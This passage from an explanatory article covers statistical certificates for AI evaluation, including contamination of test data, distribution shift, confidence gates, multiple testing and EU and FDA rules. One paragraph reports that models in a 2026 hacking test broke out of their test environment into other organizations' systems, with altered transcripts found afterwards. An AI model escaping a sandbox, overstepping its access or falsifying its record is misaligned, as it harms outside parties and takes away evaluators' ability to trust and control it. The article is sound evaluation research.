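Much of the effort goes into shortening the description. For Llama Guard 3, a safety judge with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, fine-tuning can adjust a single number per layer, rounded to two bits. These 32 numbers take 64 bits, but the usual way of rounding also stores a 16-bit scale for each layer, for a total of 576 bits. Lamb and colleagues use one scale for all the layers, which reduces the total to 80. With 10,000 examples, a training error of 10% and β = 5%, the formula gives an upper limit of 14.0% for 80 bits and 20.8% for 576.

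Across five judges and four benchmarks, their version gave the tightest certificates in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss they tried. The description's length affected the bound more than the judge's size did. But holding out data can be better. If the developer in the example set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 examples and found the same 10% error on them, the upper limit would be about 11%. The PAC-Bayes bound is more attractive when every example is needed for training.

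Either way, the bound depends on the human labels being correct. It applies only to answers from one model with fixed settings and a fixed distribution of prompts, so a judge's certificate does not carry over when the chatbot it was certified on is replaced.

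## When does a certificate stop being valid?

Replacing a model invalidates its certificate, because the evaluator measured only the old model's losses. A certificate can also be invalid when the weights haven't changed, because its validity depends on where the test data came from, what they contain and when the evaluator set the terms. Readers can't detect a problem with any of these from the final figure.

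### Test data that the model has already seen

The held-out sample must be independent of the training data. A hospital that trains a model on its own records can ensure this by setting some of them aside. Independence is much harder to ensure when a model is trained on a large part of the web, particularly if the developer keeps the training data secret.

Suppose a pretrained model gets 10% of new questions wrong. An evaluator tests it on 1,000 questions, but 400 of them were in the training data and the model answers all of those correctly. It will make about 60 errors, and the Clopper-Pearson bound will put its error rate below 7.4% with 95% confidence. With a larger sample from the same source, the bound would move closer to 6%, even though the error rate on new questions is 10%.

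*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites evidence of this kind of contamination in nearly all major language models, at levels of up to 91.8% on popular benchmarks. New benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories and discussion forums. Even benchmarks with restricted access can reach a model indirectly, for example when a developer trains it on another model's output. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that larger models are more sensitive to contamination, and that altered copies of test questions can raise scores almost as much as clean data from the same field.

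It is hard to detect reliably whether test questions were in the training data. Developers can search that data for word sequences that also occur in the test, but *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes that this search often misses rephrased questions. People without access to the training data can look for suspiciously high token probabilities, but *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) warns that these may be much less informative at the scale of pretraining.

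Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes by which answers can reach a model:

- *Direct*: the training data contain the test question, perhaps translated or paraphrased.
- *Derivative*: the training data contain the question's source. A private genomics test written from published case reports is an example.
- *Temporal*: the question asks for a prediction, such as which gene causes a disease, but the developer trained the model after scientists had found the answer.
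- *Distributional*: the question is new but follows a familiar template. Models that do well on new word problems often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.
- *Acquired*: the model finds the answer during the test, on the web or in files left in the test environment.

Keeping the test private closes only the direct route, the one that breaks independence outright. With the derivative route, a random sample of published cases can still give a valid bound for published cases, but that bound may not hold for the hospital's next patients, who have no published case reports for the model to remember.

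Whether a model gains access to the answers during a test depends on the individual run, so a benchmark's makers can't rule it out in advance. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of the test environment and into other organizations' systems. Accounts differ on whether they reached the answers. Independent investigators also found altered transcripts, so the evaluator can't rely on the model's own record to show that the environment was secure.

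The best remedy is to collect new examples at the place of use after the developer has frozen the weights. Reports about patients admitted after that date can't be in the training data. Templates that also appear in the training data do no harm if the deployed model will receive the same ones. The evaluator still has to cut off the model's outside access during the test and keep the examples from the developer, who might otherwise train the next version on them.

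Angulo and colleagues recommend that evaluators who have only an existing benchmark state which routes they have closed and write "unknown" for the rest. "Unknown" is often the only truthful entry for a model with secret training data. None of the 41 documents they audited, all of which report or discuss evaluations, addressed all five routes. The audit's detailed counts are rough because its two coders often disagreed.

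### Cases and attributes missing from the data

Reweighting can't add events that never occur in the records. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department data, which can't reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care because some events happen only in intensive care.

Scarce data cause a milder form of the problem. Li and colleagues note that non-white patients made up less than 5% of participants in more than 10,000 cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute. With α = 20%, a certificate based on such data covers populations that are up to about 25% non-white, so it doesn't cover a hospital where most patients are non-white.

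If the evaluator can limit the share u of entirely new cases, a crude bound is still possible. With a certified error rate of W on familiar cases, the overall rate is at most

$$(1-u)\,W+u ,$$

since the model can do no worse than get every new case wrong. For W = 10% and u = 5%, this is 14.5%. Anything tighter requires data from the new setting.

The data can also include the right patients but lack the attribute that distinguishes them. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier has an error rate of 33% on the tenth of patients who have dark skin and 3% on everyone else, which averages to 6%. If the records contain only age and sex, and neither is related to skin tone, then W_α is 6% for every α. This figure is correct for subpopulations defined by age and sex. But if the clinic opens a branch where half the patients have dark skin, the error rate there will be 18%.

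The limit e/α covers unrecorded attributes, but here it allows an error rate of up to 60% in a tenth of the patients, which is too loose to be much use. Recording skin tone for some of the patients and measuring the error rate directly would be better. A missing attribute can have a large effect in practice. When Li and colleagues added the true land-use class to the attributes in their satellite study, the worst-case loss of every network rose significantly.

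An evaluator who sees only age and sex would find that the new branch's patients resemble the earlier ones but that the classifier is wrong more often. The evaluator would see the same pattern if the relation between inputs and correct answers had changed.

### When the correct answers change

If a bank changes its refund rules, customers will ask the same questions as before, but some of the chatbot's old answers will be wrong. As with Messi's transfer, reweighting the old examples can't reveal these errors.

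*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well certificates stay valid under this kind of shift and under a change in the mix of requests. It studies gates that let a model act only when a confidence score is above a threshold and otherwise pass the case to a person or another system. A gate's *precision* is the share of accepted cases that the model gets right, and its *coverage* is the share of all cases that it accepts. The evaluator picks a threshold and uses the Clopper-Pearson bound to certify that precision is at least 90%.

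The shift experiments used models that sort requests to an assistant by what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, so every category is wrong. In one set of tests, out-of-scope requests became more common. In another, the researchers turned a small fraction of the models' confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests:

| Shift | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
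| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | – |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with the exact shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident correct answers become wrong | Recertify with fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident correct answers become wrong | Recertify with fresh labels | No certificate | 0% |

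Reweighting works for the first shift because out-of-scope requests become more common but no harder. It restored the promised precision only when the evaluator knew the new shares exactly. It also reduces the amount of usable data. In the original evaluation pool, 6.25% of requests were out of scope. To imitate a 30% share by discarding examples, an evaluator would keep all the out-of-scope requests but only about 16% of the rest, leaving about a fifth of the sample. A smaller sample makes a threshold harder to certify, which probably explains part of the drop in coverage.

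Reweighting can't correct for the second shift because the requests haven't changed. Fresh labels can correct for a 5% shift, but they reduce coverage by about half. At 10%, the new errors alone reach the certificate's error limit, so no threshold passes.

Monitoring caught most of these changes too late. Priye and colleagues' monitor, which labelled 5% of the traffic, detected a conditional shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes, probably because it had too few labels. Labelling 5% of 2,000 requests gives 100 labels, and a 2.5-point rise in the error rate adds only two or three errors, which is about the size of chance variation. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5% with 80% probability, in a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 540 labels.

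Changes in the mix of cases are easier to detect. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor for a language model that chooses among fixed options. The monitor compares how often the model picks each option now with how often it did before, so it needs no new labels. It detected 95% to 99% of shifts in how often each option was correct. Monitors based on confidence or on the text of the inputs missed these shifts.

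Saeed and colleagues also certified thresholds meant to keep the error rate on answered questions below 10%, each with a 10% chance of failure. With their best confidence score, the error rate exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, slightly more than the 2.7 failures the certificate would permit without any shift. With the model's highest probability as the score, it exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 tests. A good score therefore makes a certificate less fragile, but Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts. Their system certifies a separate threshold for each new kind of data once labels arrive.

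### Choosing the terms after seeing the results

An evaluator who has seen the results can often find terms under which the model passes, for example by leaving an inconvenient attribute out of Z or raising α. The earlier five-group classifier fails a 20% limit at α = 0.3 but just passes at α = 0.4, and the choice of α should depend on what the hospital needs. The evaluator should therefore record Z, α and the acceptable loss before seeing the losses. Priye and colleagues likewise require the evaluator to fix the confidence score, the grouping, the order in which to try thresholds and the population before drawing the certification sample.

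Reusing a test set to choose among models also breaks the guarantee. Suppose 20 candidates all have error rates just above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If they are tested on independent samples, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. With a shared sample it can be lower, but it may still be far above 5%. Dividing δ by 20 fixes this, and it only doubles the upper bound for a candidate with no errors in 300 trials, from 1.0% to 2.0%. Alternatively, the evaluator can choose a model on one sample and certify it on another.

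The same problem arises when a report gives a separate bound for each of many subgroups and readers can pick the ones they like. Dividing δ by the number of groups is valid but wasteful if the groups overlap, because a chance error in one then tends to appear in the others too. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the *bootstrap*, which imitates new samples by redrawing from the old one, to take account of this overlap. For error rates, the method works roughly as follows:

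1. Draw n examples at random from the held-out sample, allowing repeats.
2. For each group, calculate how far its error rate in this new sample falls below its original error rate. Multiply the gap by √p, where p is the group's share of the data.
3. Record the largest result across all the groups.
4. Repeat many times, and let t be the level that 95% of the recorded values stay below.

The upper bound for each group is its observed error rate plus t/√p. In large samples, all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability. Groups whose share is below a chosen minimum get a wider margin. The scaling by group size matters a great deal because a simpler version of the method gave vacuous bounds for all but the largest groups.

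Cherian and Candès applied this to a model that outputs a range of values meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They used 4,000 examples to check 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input. With 95% confidence, the ranges contained the right answer at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% on every interval of length 2. Dividing δ by 1,275 would have made each margin about 2.4 times as wide as the margin for a single interval.

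One fairness audit used a weaker standard for flagging a group than for certifying it, because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying it. The audit examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age in records of 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. It flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, using a procedure that limits the expected share of flags that are wrong to 10%.

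Correcting for many groups often takes fewer extra examples than expected. Priye and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 179 accepted examples for an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision in one group with a true error rate of 5%. With 50 groups, each needs 450. But if the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit of 10%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407, so a model that only just meets its target may be impossible to certify in practice.

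Merging groups reduces the data needed but can hide a badly served group inside a larger one. When Priye and colleagues allowed merging only within categories related in meaning, coverage fell by 17 to 25 points. They still advise keeping legally defined or fairness-sensitive groups separate.

### What regulators ask for

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to build statistical certificates into AI regulation. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances a system must withstand, such as glare on a car's camera. The developer then has to show that the system meets this limit. Separating the two steps stops developers from choosing a limit that suits their results and makes the authority state openly how much risk is acceptable.

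The developer's test uses two existing tools, neither of which needs access to the model's weights. RoMA takes one input, disturbs it at random many times and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these values and calculates how often a disturbance would cause an error. gRoMA averages the results over n inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality,

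$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} ,$$

where δ is the tolerated probability that the bound is wrong.

Levy and Perl admit that this margin is "notoriously conservative", so developers may have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. With 300 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is 7.1 percentage points even if the estimated failure rate is zero. If developers instead tested each input with one random disturbance and counted the failures, they could use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is 1.0% when no input fails.

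The problem is far worse in the paper's main example, an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. The paper says that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance, but it doesn't give the number. At 99% confidence, reducing the margin to one in a billion takes 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs. Even the exact bound would take 4.6 billion trials without a failure. The example describes a procedure and doesn't report a test of a real braking system.

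RoMA's assumption of a normal distribution is another weak point, because small errors in the distribution's shape greatly affect estimates for such rare events. In one test on typing errors, where the distribution wasn't normal, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. That gap of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times one in a billion. Levy and Perl accept that the guarantee fails if the values aren't normally distributed. They also exclude fairness and unfamiliar inputs from its scope, and say that a material change in the environment immediately invalidates the certificate. gRoMA starts from inputs that the model already classifies correctly, so its result leaves out ordinary errors and isn't a bound on the overall error rate.

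Current law requires less precise evidence. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and law enforcement. Levy and Perl write that providers must document that their systems meet the requirements, but Article 15 doesn't specify what form the evidence must take. They add that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

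Technical standards could fill some of this gap. Under the Act, a system that follows a *harmonised standard* published in the EU's Official Journal counts as meeting the corresponding requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission first checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists January 6, 2026 as the close of the comment period for prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists another draft, prEN 18283, on measuring and managing bias.

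Neither is finished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only a standard on quality management had come out by then. The delay is one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A buyer therefore can't yet rely on the high-risk rules for a limit on subgroup errors.

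The US Food and Drug Administration regulates machine-learning systems for medical use. In 2021, Subbaswamy and colleagues expected that developers would increasingly have to use high-quality evaluations to prove that such systems are safe. They suggested that a "warning label" for users could include the subpopulation on which a model does worst. A hospital could ask for such a label in its purchase contract before any regulator requires it.

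### What a certificate should state

A buyer can check a certificate only if it states all the conditions on which the figure depends. For a diagnostic model, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, with an alert threshold of 0.7 |
| Data source | 3,000 adults chosen at random from one hospital's emergency patients, March to August 2026, all admitted after the release of version 3.2 |
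| Core attributes Z | Any attributes, recorded or not |
| Smallest share α | 10% |
| Loss and limit | Share of patients misdiagnosed, at most 8% |
| Result | 15 errors, so at most 7.7% in any such subpopulation |
| Confidence level | 95%, for one model and one claim |
| Expiry | August 31, 2027, or earlier if the model, the laboratory equipment or the admission rules change |

The result comes from the e/α limit, which holds for any attributes. Fifteen errors in 3,000 patients put the average error rate e below 0.77%, and dividing by α = 10% gives 7.7%. An evaluator who instead estimates W_α by regression must list the attributes in Z. A certificate based on distance must give the radius ρ and say how distance is measured.

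The model version on a certificate should cover everything that affects the output, including any denoiser, system prompt or sampling settings. For a language model, the description of the loss should include the judge and its measured error rate. The data source entry should include what the evaluator knows about contamination, even if that is "unknown". The confidence level means little unless the certificate also gives the number of models and subgroups the evaluator tested on the same sample.

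Setting the expiry date requires judgment, because a sample from 2026 contains no information about how quickly patients or medical practice will change. Levy and Perl require recertification whenever the system changes materially or its area of use changes. A fixed expiry date also protects against changes that nobody has noticed, and a hospital that labels a few hundred new cases every few months can set a later one.
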